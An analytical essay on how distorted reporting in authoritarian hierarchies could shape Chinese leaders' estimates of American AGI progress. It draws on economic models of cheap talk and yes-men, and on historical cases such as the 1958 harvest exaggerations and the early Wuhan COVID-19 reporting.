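# Distorted reporting to authoritarian leaders and Chinese estimates of American AGI progress

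## What reaches a leader about a rival's technology

Political leaders see little of the world for themselves and depend on reports from lower officials and agencies, who often have a stake in how the leader takes the news. The resulting distortion is usually thought to be worst in centralized authoritarian systems, where one person's displeasure can end a career and no free press or opposition party offers a second account. Familiar examples from China are the inflated harvest figures of 1958 and the reporting on COVID-19 in its first weeks. The same problem may affect the Chinese government's judgment of how far American companies have progressed toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

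Suppose an analyst at a research institute in Beijing has good evidence that an American laboratory is close to AGI. She writes a report for the head of her institute, who edits it and sends it to a ministry, where an official decides whether it is worth the minister's time. If the minister passes it on, it goes to the staff who prepare Xi Jinping's reading, who have many other things to show him. Each of these people can soften, exaggerate or withhold the report, which affects what Xi believes and when. This could matter a great deal because a leader who thinks a rival is months away from a decisive advantage may consider attacking the project while he still can.

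A report on a rival's technology can be inflated, deflated or late. An inflated report puts the rival's progress above what the evidence supports. The best-known Chinese case of inflation concerns grain. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid growth, local officials exaggerated their yields and the *People's Daily* promoted often spurious record harvests as "high-yield agricultural satellites", according to *Political fact checking and its effects on public attitudes*. A deflated report puts the rival's progress too low. Its domestic counterpart is a cover-up. The Associated Press's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship* describes one in Shanxi province, where officials gave reporters cash and gold ingots to hide a mine accident that killed 38 people. A late report is accurate but arrives after the time to act on it. Doctors in Wuhan were warning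 one another about a new virus at the end of 2019. According to the same article, a story from the state news agency Xinhua about eight arrested "rumormongers", who were in fact some of these doctors, discouraged others from speaking up and left the central leadership unaware of the spread.

The same applies to the analyst's report. If her evidence points to AGI in about five years and Xi reads "next year", the report is inflated. If he reads "not for decades", it is deflated. If he reads "five years" four and a half years after she wrote it, it is late.

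A report is inflated or deflated if it claims more or less than the evidence available at the time supported, so a careful report can still turn out false. An inflated report can also carry bad news. Provincial officials inflated grain yields because high yields were good news. Rapid American progress is bad news for a Chinese leader, but a ministry that wants a larger budget may be happy to report it.

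### How a Chinese leader learns things

The economists Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, write that dictators end up in an informational vacuum "almost as a rule", because the bodies that should gather and sift information for them fail to do so. The Chinese Communist Party has long known about this danger and has built many mechanisms to counter it.

Information about a rival's technology ordinarily reaches leaders through the party and state hierarchy. Party committees from townships to provinces have a general office, or a smaller equivalent, that handles their paperwork and information. Tsai (2026) notes in *Reshaping the State* that the committee's leading official manages this office directly, so the person whom bad news would embarrass also runs the office that reports it. At the top, the Central General Office serves the party's leaders. Since 1984 its Secretarial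 Bureau has received items from provinces and agencies over dedicated confidential phone lines, and it limits how many they may send. According to *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, a chapter of the same book, Guangxi, a region of some 50 million people, may ordinarily send two a day. (The figure comes from a 2017 interview with a staff member and may have changed.) The quota keeps leaders from being overwhelmed, but somebody must then choose what to send, and an uncertain claim about a foreign laboratory could easily lose out to news of a flood or a strike.

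The party does not trust this route entirely, so it has opened channels that let leaders get information without relying on the officials it concerns. In 2017 the General Office reportedly had more than 200 "reporting points" in local departments, companies and schools, whose informants could write to Beijing without going through their superiors. The office rewards them if the information meets the leaders' approval, which gives them a reason to leave out unwelcome news. Some private correspondents write to leaders as well. Tsai mentions Jiang Yinxiang, a farmer whom Xi met when he worked in Zhejiang and whose letters he is said to still receive. *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016), a study of false performance figures in local government, describes how higher authorities go straight to the raw data instead of accepting totals that each level could have inflated. Inspection teams from Beijing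 serve a similar purpose in provinces, ministries and state companies. These methods work best when the facts can be checked directly, and an inspector can open a granary in Henan but cannot walk into a laboratory in San Francisco.

China's intelligence services are probably the channel best placed to learn what an American company has not published. Local bureaus of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian service, used to ask party committees for instructions and submit their reports to them. Reforms that began in 2016 and 2017 ended the committees' authority over the bureaus and gave the ministry control of their personnel and budgets, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical*. Reports therefore pass through one fewer group with local interests to protect. What happens to them between the ministry and Xi is far less clear. The Cipher Brief's *The Black Box of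 China's Chinese Intelligence Services*, an undated piece whose picture of the local bureaus predates those reforms, says outsiders know little about how the services assess what they collect or deliver it to decision-makers. It suggests that services preoccupied with internal security, as China's are, tend to confirm a leadership's worst fears about its adversaries, above all the United States. This would point towards inflated reports, but the piece gives no example.

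Journalists and researchers in China write internal reference reports (*neican*) for officials rather than the public, and the reports go directly to decision-makers without passing up through the hierarchy, according to The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*. The more secret a report is, the fewer people receive it. According to The China Story, a website on Chinese affairs, top-secret material goes mainly to provincial party secretaries and members of the Politburo, the party's ruling body of about two dozen people. Some reports cover foreign countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *New China News Agency* lists a twice-weekly Xinhua bulletin called *Internal Reference on International Affairs*.

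A successful report comes back with a *pishi*, a comment that a leader writes on the document to approve a course of action or say who should handle it. Chinese academics covet these comments. Some universities and think tanks value one from a provincial leader or above as much as an article in a core journal, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. An analyst in Beijing therefore has a reason to write something a leader will want to comment on, which could as easily be an alarming claim about American AI as a soothing one.

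An analyst may not dare to write an unwelcome report. A dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists interviewed by the Associated Press in 2022 said that writers had become cautious even in secret memos. Most newspapers and universities can send reports only to local and provincial officials, while a few outlets such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily* write directly for top leaders. In March 2022 Hu Wei, a government adviser who thought that China should distance itself from Russia's war in Ukraine, published his argument online. Zhao Tong of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said Hu did this because he worried that his bosses would not approve an internal report. Censors blocked the essay within hours, after more than 100,000 people had viewed it. The case is useful evidence because it concerns foreign policy, where no local official had a scandal to hide. But it is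 a single case, the account of Hu's motive is secondhand, and the AP says the effect on top leaders' decisions is unclear.

Above the individual agencies are the central commissions, party bodies that bring together the heads of several agencies. Wuthnow (2022), in testimony to an American congressional commission, credits Xi with leading the reform of a vast apparatus for national security decisions over the previous decade. One purpose of the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, was to stop security agencies from working in isolation, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. The political scientist Tyler Jost also distinguishes "integrated" from "siloed" systems by whether agencies see each other's information. Xi's trusted associate Cai Qi, director of the Central General Office since 2023, also runs the National Security Commission's office. He therefore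 heads offices on two of the main official routes to Xi, though Tsai adds that the Secretarial Bureau often reports to the supreme leader without going through the director.

Outside experts address the Politburo by invitation at its "collective study sessions", where a specialist lectures the members. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) notes that the sessions also serve to build agreement among leaders and send signals to lower officials. Two sessions have covered AI. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured in April 2025, according to the official summary translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the second session, Helen Toner of CSET called Zheng an "old-school" machine learning researcher, whose work on computer vision lay outside the areas then booming. She also noted that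 the summary mentioned neither large language models nor AGI. She cautioned that this was a brief glimpse, and a summary for publication is a poor guide to what people said in the room. But if Zheng's field did shape his lecture, the Politburo may have heard an honest expert who was not the best person to ask about AGI.

The last channel is the open press and the internet. Xi's staff can read an American company's announcement on the day it appears. The Chinese internet is a less reliable source than it looks, because internal reports now draw heavily on online material that censors have already filtered. American technical papers and test results don't pass through Chinese censors before publication, but censorship may limit what Chinese commentators feel free to write about them.

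### Four sources of error

Leaders are sometimes wrong about a rival because frightened subordinates misled them. There are three other possible causes, and a better reporting system would not fix some of them.

Deliberate distortion means that an official reports something he knows is wrong or withholds what he knows. It is hard to prove, since a false report looks the same whether or not its author believed it. The best evidence is usually a conflicting account by the same person. According to the Associated Press, Liao Jun, the Xinhua reporter who wrote about the "rumormongers", assured the public that the disease did not spread from person to person while warning senior officials in a confidential report that something dangerous had surfaced. In that case the public got the less accurate account. Evidence that a leader was misled would be a candid private note by an official who had sent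 him a reassuring memo.

Analysts can misjudge a rival's technology even when they aren't afraid to report what they believe. Researchers in California can speak freely and still differ by decades about when AGI will arrive, so an estimate from Beijing that turns out to be badly wrong is weak evidence that anyone distorted it.

A rival's secrecy or exaggeration can also mislead a leader. An American laboratory may keep its strongest system private for months, or a company seeking investors may overstate its progress. An analyst who faithfully reports the evidence she has will then be wrong, even though she has not distorted it. Better spies might prevent this kind of error, but it would persist even if officials were more willing to report unwelcome findings.

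Finally, a leader can receive an accurate report in good time and reject it. Stalin's dismissal of warnings about the German invasion of 1941 is the standard example. How easily this happens depends on the leader's prior, the probability he gives to a claim before the report arrives. A leader who thinks AGI is a Silicon Valley sales pitch will need a lot of evidence to change his mind. His skepticism may even be reasonable. If Xi believes that ministries exaggerate foreign threats to win money, he will discount their honest warnings too, so distortion in one report can cause him to reject another.

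### Why a rival's technology is a different subject

Most of what scholars know about false reporting in China concerns domestic matters. American AI differs from these in some ways that make false reporting more likely and in others that make it less likely.

Chinese officials are not to blame for what an American company achieves, which removes one of the strongest motives for concealing it. By contrast, a county secretary who has promised a record harvest is implicated in a poor one, and health officials in Wuhan had reason to fear blame for an outbreak in their city. Officials who promised that China would catch up with America, or who dismissed an earlier warning, still have something to lose when the news is bad.

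The evidence about American AI is also foreign, and part of it is public. In December 2019, local authorities could withhold the crucial facts about the new virus because those facts were in Wuhan hospitals, but no Chinese authority can keep an American product launch secret. A subordinate who told Xi that American AI had stalled would run some risk that Xi had read otherwise. This protection is only partial, because the most important facts, such as what a laboratory's unreleased systems can do, are the least likely to be public.

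The third difference seems to me the most troubling. False reports about grain or an epidemic are eventually exposed, because the grain is weighed or eaten and the sick fill hospitals. A forecast that an American laboratory will reach AGI in two years can't be checked until the two years are up, and even then people may disagree about whether the system qualifies. By that time a decision about an attack would be long past. Meanwhile Xi has little to judge the analyst by except whether she sounds right to him, which is the situation the economist Canice Prendergast described in his 1993 model of "yes men".

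Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can read the reports on American AI that reach Xi, so the evidence has to come from other cases. China's harvest figures, citizens' complaints and the Wuhan outbreak are the easiest to check, because people could later compare the reports with the facts, but they concern domestic reporting and are the least like reporting on American AI. Soviet assessments of the American atomic bomb, the Space Shuttle and missile defence are much closer, because a centralized government was trying to judge a rival's technology despite secrecy and its own suspicions. The period before the 2003 Iraq war lets us compare a dictatorship with a democracy and ask how much of the distortion is specific to dictatorships. China's own foreign crises show how the present system, or its recent predecessors, handled news from abroad. Most of these cases are famous because something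 went wrong. An unwelcome report that reached the leader and persuaded him would have left much less of a trace, so the cases are a poor guide to how often distortion happens.

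## Why subordinates shade their reports

Economists have studied misreporting with small mathematical models in which everyone reasons well and acts in their own interest. These models leave out fear, vanity and friendship, but they show how a report can be wrong even when nobody reasons badly, and sometimes in which direction.

### Advisers who want something else

A leader and his adviser may want different things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment of this problem. In its model, an adviser knows something the listener does not and sends him a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because the adviser loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it.

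As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose American progress towards AGI lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and the leader starts out thinking every point equally likely. A weapons ministry wants him to respond as if progress were 10 points further along than it is, because a bigger response brings the ministry more money. If he took its figures literally, it would report 50 when it saw 40. He knows this and would subtract 10, so it would report 60 instead, and he would subtract 20. Each adjustment prompts another, so the ministry cannot credibly report an exact figure.

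The ministry can report honestly if its reports are vaguer. Suppose it says only "low", meaning 0 to 30, or "high", meaning 30 to 100, and the leader treats these as 15 and 65, the midpoints. If the true figure is exactly 30, the ministry would like him to act on 40, which is 25 points from both readings, so it has no preference between them. Below 30 it prefers to say "low" and above 30 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie. Crawford and Sobel found that honest communication takes this form quite generally: the adviser reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the ranges become narrower as the two parties' interests converge. If the ministry wanted the leader to act on a figure only 5 points above the truth, three ranges would be possible. If it wanted 25 points or more, its reports would be worthless.

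The leader's beliefs in this model are right on average but imprecise, since he can't tell a true 31 from a true 95. They end up inflated only if he underestimates how much the ministry wants the money. The model also suggests that a "low" report deserves more trust than a "high" one. "Low" covers a narrower range, because a ministry that profits from alarm has little reason to send reassuring news unless it is true.

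Advisers can also mislead by keeping quiet. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) models an adviser who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, and who wants policy to stay closer to the status quo than the leader does. The leader reacts more strongly to evidence from an adviser he knows to be able, so an able adviser who fears his reaction may stay silent where a mediocre one would report. This seems to fit a Chinese intelligence officer who has good evidence of an American breakthrough but fears a war, and who might say nothing because Xi would trust her enough to act.

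### Reporting what the boss expects

These advisers care about what the leader does, but an analyst may care more about what he thinks of her. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a firm that wants a worker to put effort into finding something out but cannot objectively measure whether she got it right. The firm relies on a supervisor's opinion of her work, and he compares her answer with his own rough idea. If she can find out what that idea is, she gains by moving her answer towards it.

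A firm that ties a worker's rewards to her supervisor's judgment gives her a reason to work hard, but also a reason to conform to the supervisor's views. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Chinese universities that reward analysts when a leader writes a comment on their reports have taken the opposite approach.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, points out that a boss in this model ought to hide his opinion until the last possible moment, since an employee who knows it has no need to investigate. Yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who will think less of them if their staff disagree. The second explanation could apply to a Chinese minister. Xi has no boss, but the published summaries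 of events such as the Politburo's study sessions make some of his opinions plain too, so an analyst can learn a good deal about what he thinks from the newspaper.

Even an adviser with no interest in flattery may lean towards what the leader finds plausible. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser and a leader who largely agree about which project is best, but the leader can also reject them all. The adviser would rather he accepted something, so she recommends projects that look better to him, sometimes even when both would gain from a different choice. By analogy, an analyst worried about an obscure training method might write about a famous chatbot instead, because Xi is likely to take that warning seriously.

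### An analyst and a skeptical leader

A numerical example shows the effect of conformity. Let "near" mean that an American company will reach AGI within two years, and "far" that none will. Suppose Xi and an analyst in Beijing both start with a prior of 0.1 for "near". The analyst then receives a series of signals, each of which is right 80% of the time. Xi also forms his own impression, perhaps from the news or a conversation, which is right 70% of the time. The analyst must write one word, "near" or "far", and she earns a reward if it matches Xi's impression, which she can't see.

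Suppose her first signal is "near". In 1,000 such situations, AGI would be near in 100 and far in 900. The signal would be "near" in 80 of the 100 and, by mistake, in 180 of the 900. The probability that AGI is near is therefore 80 out of 260, or 0.31, up from 0.1. But the chance that Xi's impression is "near" is only 0.31 × 0.7 + 0.69 × 0.3, or 0.42, so she writes "far" because it is more likely to match his impression. After a second "near" signal, the probability that AGI is near is 0.64 and the chance that his impression is "near" is 0.56, so she writes "near", one signal late.

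| Xi's prior for "near" | Analyst's signals | Probability that AGI is near | Chance that Xi's impression is "near" | What she writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one "near" | 0.31 | 0.42 | "far" |
| 0.1 | two "near" | 0.64 | 0.56 | "near" |
| 0.5 | one "near" | 0.80 | 0.62 | "near" |
| 0.9 | one "far" | 0.69 | 0.58 | "near" |
| 0.9 | two "far" | 0.36 | 0.44 | "far" |

When Xi's prior is 0.1, the analyst writes "far" after one signal whichever way it points, so her report contains no information. If Xi understands this, he stays at 0.1. If he mistakes "far" for an honest account of her signal when it pointed the other way, he drops to 0.03 although the evidence supports 0.31. A leader considering an attack might treat those two figures very differently, even though both are below a half.

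When Xi's prior is 0.9, the same rule hides the first "far" signal. The analyst writes "near", and Xi, if he trusts her, raises his estimate to 0.97 when the evidence supports 0.69. Her report is now inflated, though her incentives haven't changed. The pressure to agree pushes reports towards what the leader already believes, so we can't say whether it makes Chinese estimates of American AI too high or too low until we know what Xi believes. If he is undecided, she reports the first signal accurately. If he is very skeptical, with a prior of 0.01, she needs four "near" signals in a row before she writes "near".

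An analyst who cared only about being right would also write "far" at 0.31, since "far" is more likely to be correct. So part of the damage comes from asking for a single word. If Xi asked for a probability and she answered honestly, he would learn that the risk had tripled.

A yes-man and an honest analyst differ most when they hear gossip about the leader's views. Suppose a friend on Xi's staff tells the yes-man that Xi's impression is "far", and such tips are right three times in four. Even if she were certain that AGI was near, the chance that Xi's impression was "near" would be only 0.44, so she will write "far" however much evidence she collects. An analyst rewarded for accuracy would treat the tip as weak evidence, which a few good signals would outweigh. In general, a yes-man has no reason to gather evidence of her own once her information about the leader's impression is more reliable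 than his information about the world.

### Money, blame and distance

Other pressures don't depend on what the leader believes. An agency whose budget grows with a threat has a reason to report "near" to any leader. Suppose a ministry passes on every "near" signal and also reports half of its "far" signals as "near". A leader who takes its reports at face value will raise their probability that American AGI is near from 0.1 to 0.31 after each "near" report, even when the underlying signal was "far". If the leader knows the ministry does this, the same report will raise the probability only to 0.14, so the leader will underreact when the signal really was "near".

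Fear of a false alarm has the opposite effect. Suppose a correct warning earns an official one unit of credit, a mistaken one loses him four, and silence leaves his credit unchanged. He should warn only if he thinks the probability that he is right is above 0.8. If he starts at 0.1, two "near" signals raise his estimate to 0.64, and he waits. A third raises it to 0.88, and he speaks. The three signals might take three weeks or three years to arrive, and after three years the warning could come too late to be useful. Leaders could punish silence as well, but a missed threat may only come to light years later, when the official has moved to another job.

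Both pressures could exist in the same government at once. A research ministry that wants money for computing might overstate American progress while an intelligence officer who would have to answer for a mistaken warning keeps his doubts to himself. Which of them Xi listens to would then matter more than how able either is.

Distance from the leader adds to all of this. The analyst's report goes through five hand-offs between her desk and Xi's. If each person passes on bad news 80% of the time, the chance that it reaches him is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so about two-thirds of the warnings are lost even though nobody in the chain is especially timid. Shading also compounds. If the analyst writes 0.64 and the figure is lowered by 10% at each hand-off, Xi reads 0.38.

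A bypass channel, or second route, with only two hand-offs would deliver the warning 64% of the time. With both routes in use, at least one copy would arrive about three times in four, assuming the routes fail independently. If officials on both routes fear the same person, or report to him, the second route adds much less.

A leader who knows how easily warnings get lost on the way to him should take little comfort from silence. Suppose Xi puts the probability that AGI is near at 0.1, and an analyst would certainly send a warning if it were near and would never send a mistaken one. If every warning reached Xi, hearing nothing would lower his estimate to zero. If only a third got through, it should lower his estimate only to about 0.07.

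### Loyal advisers and able ones

The discussion so far has treated the leader's subordinates as given, but he usually appoints them and may have reasons to prefer bad ones. Egorov and Sonin made this argument in a 2011 paper on dictators and their viziers, and they summarize it in their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026).

A dictator relies on his vizier to tell him whether the enemies challenging him are strong or weak. Strong enemies win only if the vizier betrays the dictator, while a vizier who betrays him to weak enemies fails and is punished. An able vizier rarely mistakes a weak enemy for a strong one, which saves the dictator from wasting money on false threats. But it also means that when the vizier does see a strong enemy, he is nearly sure that treason will succeed.

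In their notation, θ is the probability that the enemy is weak, c is the cost of punishment, and λ is the vizier's competence, the probability that he recognizes a weak enemy as weak. Strong enemies always look strong to him. When the enemy looks strong, he betrays the dictator for any bribe larger than

θ / (1 − θ) × c × (1 − λ).

Suppose that half of all enemies are weak and that being punished is as bad as losing 10. A vizier with a competence of 0.9 will switch sides for any bribe above 1. One with a competence of 0.2 will hold out for more than 8, because he worries that an enemy who looks strong is really weak, and that the dictator will survive and execute him. Less competent viziers are more loyal because they are worse at judging when betrayal is safe. A dictator can't fix this with a harsher contract, because he can't punish anyone once he has fallen.

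One of the paper's authors called it a "toy model", impractical for precise forecasts, in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013). But it adds a case missing from Prendergast's yes-man model, where the worker knows the answer and shades it. An incompetent vizier may report exactly what he believes and still be wrong, so encouraging him to speak freely wouldn't help much.

In a later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), Egorov and Sonin study how the problem develops over a ruler's career. In each period the ruler appoints an adviser, who learns something about whether the regime is vulnerable. The ruler then chooses between a safe policy, which lowers her payoff, and a risky one, which does not. She loses power only if the regime is vulnerable and she chooses the risky policy. An adviser who sees danger can betray her by reporting that all is well, in the hope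 of a reward from the opposition.

A ruler who survives a challenge must decide whether to execute the loser. Execution makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it also gives her a reputation for killing rivals, so an opponent who takes power will have good reason to kill her rather than risk her return. Because she would now lose her life along with her office, she cares more about betrayal and chooses a less competent adviser, whose bad advice makes a fatal mistake more likely. The cycle is hard to escape because she can't undo her reputation and so has little reason to stop executing people.

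The paper applies this to Vladimir Putin, who ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to the paper, he came to rely on old personal connections rather than professional officials during his quarter-century in power, and gave high-level posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support it. The war turned out to be far longer and costlier than the limited operation Russian officials had described.

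Egorov and Sonin write that their model is "not a theory of war", and they call the evidence of a botched decision anecdotal. The adviser in the model reports on whether the ruler could fall from power, not on the strength of a foreign army. To apply the model to foreign armies, we have to assume that a man chosen for loyalty is a poor judge of both, which is plausible but isn't part of the mathematics. They also concede that each decision in their historical examples could have been justified in advance. Sonin (2024) argues in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* that no single model can account for the invasion. In his view, Putin and his circle would not have wanted the war without Russia's imperial ideology, and would not have gone through with it without a corrupt and personalized state. Putin might therefore have wanted Ukraine even if he had been better informed.

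The evidence from China for a trade-off between loyalty and competence is mixed. The survey cites Bai and Zhou, who found that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim concluded that the party later avoided this problem by rotating officials between jobs and promoting from within. Shih, Adolph and Liu found that nepotism still mattered a lot at the highest level. Mattingly examined 12,000 military appointments and found that when a regime's worries shift from foreign threats to domestic ones, it favours loyal officers over those with combat experience. If the reverse also holds, alarm about American AI might lead Xi to appoint better advisers, at least on that subject.

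Egorov told Kellogg Insight in *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that replacing China's president every ten years had kept the spiral in check. With term limits gone, he saw "no reason to believe" that Xi's second decade would avoid it, though it might develop slowly. This is a prediction from the model, and he offered no evidence that Xi's advisers had become worse.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in the 1990s that repression makes a ruler less secure because frightened people hide their opinions from him. This is usually called the dictator's dilemma. The standard example is Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In December 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting cheers, but the crowd jeered. He looks astonished in the video. He and his wife were executed four days later.

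*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows that Wintrobe's conclusion holds only under some conditions. Repression hides discontent, but it also makes discontent easier to crush, since the police are already employed. In the paper's model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see a public sign of support, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets this sign, while an unpopular one is more likely to get it the more he represses. The ruler can then pay to mobilize his security forces, which keeps him safe, or save the money and take the risk.

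Suppose that the chance the ruler is popular is 0.3, and that the opposition will challenge him unless it thinks the chance is at least 0.6. In a mildly repressive country, an unpopular ruler might get cheers only 10% of the time, so cheers raise the chance that he is popular to 0.81. The opposition stays at home and there is no dilemma. In a more repressive country, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers half the time, cheers raise the chance only to 0.46, and the opposition will challenge him if he doesn't mobilize. Mobilizing is still expensive, so he may gamble on being popular, as Ceaușescu did. In a very repressive country, almost everyone cheers whatever they think, but mobilizing is cheap, so he does it every time and survives without knowing whether he is popular. Gehlbach and colleagues add that partly competitive elections can ease the dilemma, because a win that isn't wholly rigged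 persuades the opposition that the ruler has real support.

The model is about a ruler's popularity at home, so it applies to American AI only loosely. Xi could face a similar choice between acting against a threat that may not exist and ignoring one that may. At home, a very repressive ruler has a way out of this choice, because a large police force makes it easy to arrest dissidents who may not be dangerous. But that police force doesn't make it any easier to attack an American laboratory that may not be close to AGI. When the threat is foreign, then, repression deprives him of information without making it easier to act on what little he has.

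### When the models stop applying

Most of these results depend on the leader having no good way to check what he hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which advisers can send any message they like, as in Sobel and Crawford's, from models in which advisers' information is verifiable, so they can withhold it but can't lie.

An adviser who wants to mislead a leader can still be driven to tell the truth if his evidence is verifiable. Imagine that a ministry wants Xi to believe that American progress is low, and that he takes silence to mean progress is at 100 out of 100. If the ministry's evidence puts it at 99, it will do better to show him. Silence then still implies something worse than 99, so a ministry with evidence of 98 will also want to speak, and so on down the scale. Denisenko and colleagues note that this argument breaks down if the leader isn't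 sure that the adviser knows anything. When an American company is secretive, a ministry can believably say that it could not find out. Ordering officials to hand over everything they have doesn't solve the problem either, because Denisenko and colleagues find that such a rule gets more out of an adviser who already has the information but discourages an able one from looking for it.

A leader who is already well informed gets better reports, because an analyst who wants to match his view has to be right herself. If Xi's own impression were right 95% of the time instead of 70%, the analyst with a friend on his staff would write "near" after three "near" signals, whatever her friend had told her.

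Conformity also weakens if disagreement is rewarded. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe people who contradict an instruction to show that they have good information of their own. A young analyst at a leading university might make her name that way, but the strategy is riskier for someone whose superiors have to approve the report before it goes anywhere. Organizations can also rely less on personal judgment when they hand out rewards. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) say that firms do this by making pay less sensitive to performance and by following bureaucratic rules. They add that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can itself create yes-men.

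The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy. Nobody can do that yet for forecasts of AGI itself, but a ministry could ask its analysts for probabilities on near-term questions, such as what an American company's next model will be able to do, and record who was right. An analyst with a good record on six-month questions would then have some protection when she wrote something unwelcome about a longer period. This still requires a superior who is willing to keep these records, and he might not like what he learns from them about his own judgment.

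## Harvest figures and citizens' complaints in China

Outsiders can rarely tell how far officials' reports differ from what the officials know, because they usually see neither. Two cases in China are exceptions. After the Great Leap Forward, the government recalculated the harvests that local leaders had exaggerated. In 2014, somebody leaked the emails of a local propaganda office, which contained both the complaints it had passed to its superiors and those it had withheld.

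### The harvest of 1958

By early 1958 it was dangerous to be cautious in front of Mao. He attacked Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, who helped run economic planning, for "rightist conservatism" until both confessed their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the party leader of Henan province, lost his post for doubting Mao's policies, while Ke Qingshi, who supported them, rose to the Politburo. In *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue that these examples led local officials to start competing to report the best harvest.

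On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equivalent to about 15 tons a hectare. By September Qinghai province had claimed more than four times as much. In a similar contest over rice, Guangdong claimed the equivalent of 450 tons a hectare, about sixty times the average Chinese rice yield today.

Provinces exaggerated their harvests too. Shandong claimed 50 million tons of grain but had harvested 12 million. Sichuan claimed twice its real harvest. Jilin, which specialized in heavy industry, exaggerated least, by 13%. In total, the 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list claimed 417 million tons and harvested 186 million.

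The leadership knew that some of the harvest figures were false. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, sent Mao a national estimate of 425 million tons that already allowed for local exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million. In Prendergast's yes-man model, the boss understands his subordinates' incentives and corrects for them. Tan and Mao also corrected for them, but by far too little, and Fan and colleagues blame wishful thinking, which the model leaves out. The correction was also hard to make, because no single discount is right for both a province that exaggerates by 13% and one that exaggerates by more than 300%.

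Beijing had few ways to check harvest figures. Private grain markets were illegal, so there were no rising prices to signal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated record harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The national statistics bureau relied on local bureaus that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the provincial bureaus to report whatever agricultural figures would please those leaders, and to keep the genuine ones in case Beijing asked for them later. This is strong evidence that the distortion was deliberate, because the bureaus had the genuine figures and reported different ones.

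The false figures mattered because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. From 1955 to 1957 it set each area's quota for three years at a time, based on normal yields. In 1958 it switched to the estimated output of the coming harvest, so an exaggerated estimate led directly to a higher quota. Before the Leap the state took a little under 30% of the crop. A province that claimed double its real harvest and owed 30% of the claim would have to hand over 60% of its grain.

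Nationally, procurement rose by less than that, but it should have fallen, because the 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the one before. Fan and colleagues give the increase as both 10% and 14.5%, so the state's share of the crop grew to about 1.3 times its 1958 level. Mao, worried about what to do with the surplus, had proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell by about a tenth in 1959. China also exported more grain that year than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died of the famine in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates for the whole famine run from 16 million to 30 million.

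### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

In the summer of 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter that criticized the radicalism of the Leap and the widespread false reporting of yields. Mao purged him, even though he had said nothing about famine.

An official who had claimed a record harvest in 1958 could not correct the figure without admitting he had lied. After Lushan, he would also have been repeating the opinion that had ruined the defence minister. Local leaders kept reporting high yields while actual yields fell.

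A few officials did report grain shortages in 1959. Beijing expressed concern and told them to find their own solutions, and several months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders tried to cover this up and stopped refugees from leaving. When Mao learned of it in October 1960, he sent colleagues to investigate the countryside and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home region of Hunan in early 1961 and came back convinced that the famine was real. Leaders could have made such checks about two years earlier.

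### What Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues try to infer what each level of government knew from how it handled grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial leaders decided how much of the remaining state grain to sell back to villages that had run short. If Beijing knew where the famine was worst, it should have taken less from those provinces, and if provincial leaders knew, they should have sold more back. The table shows their estimates for every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell below its average for 1955 to 1957.

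| Year | Grain Beijing took out of the province | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 26 tons less | 23 tons more |
| 1956 | 32 tons less | 31 tons more |
| 1959 | 7 tons more | 15 tons more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 11 tons more |
| 1961 | 11 tons less | 5 tons more |

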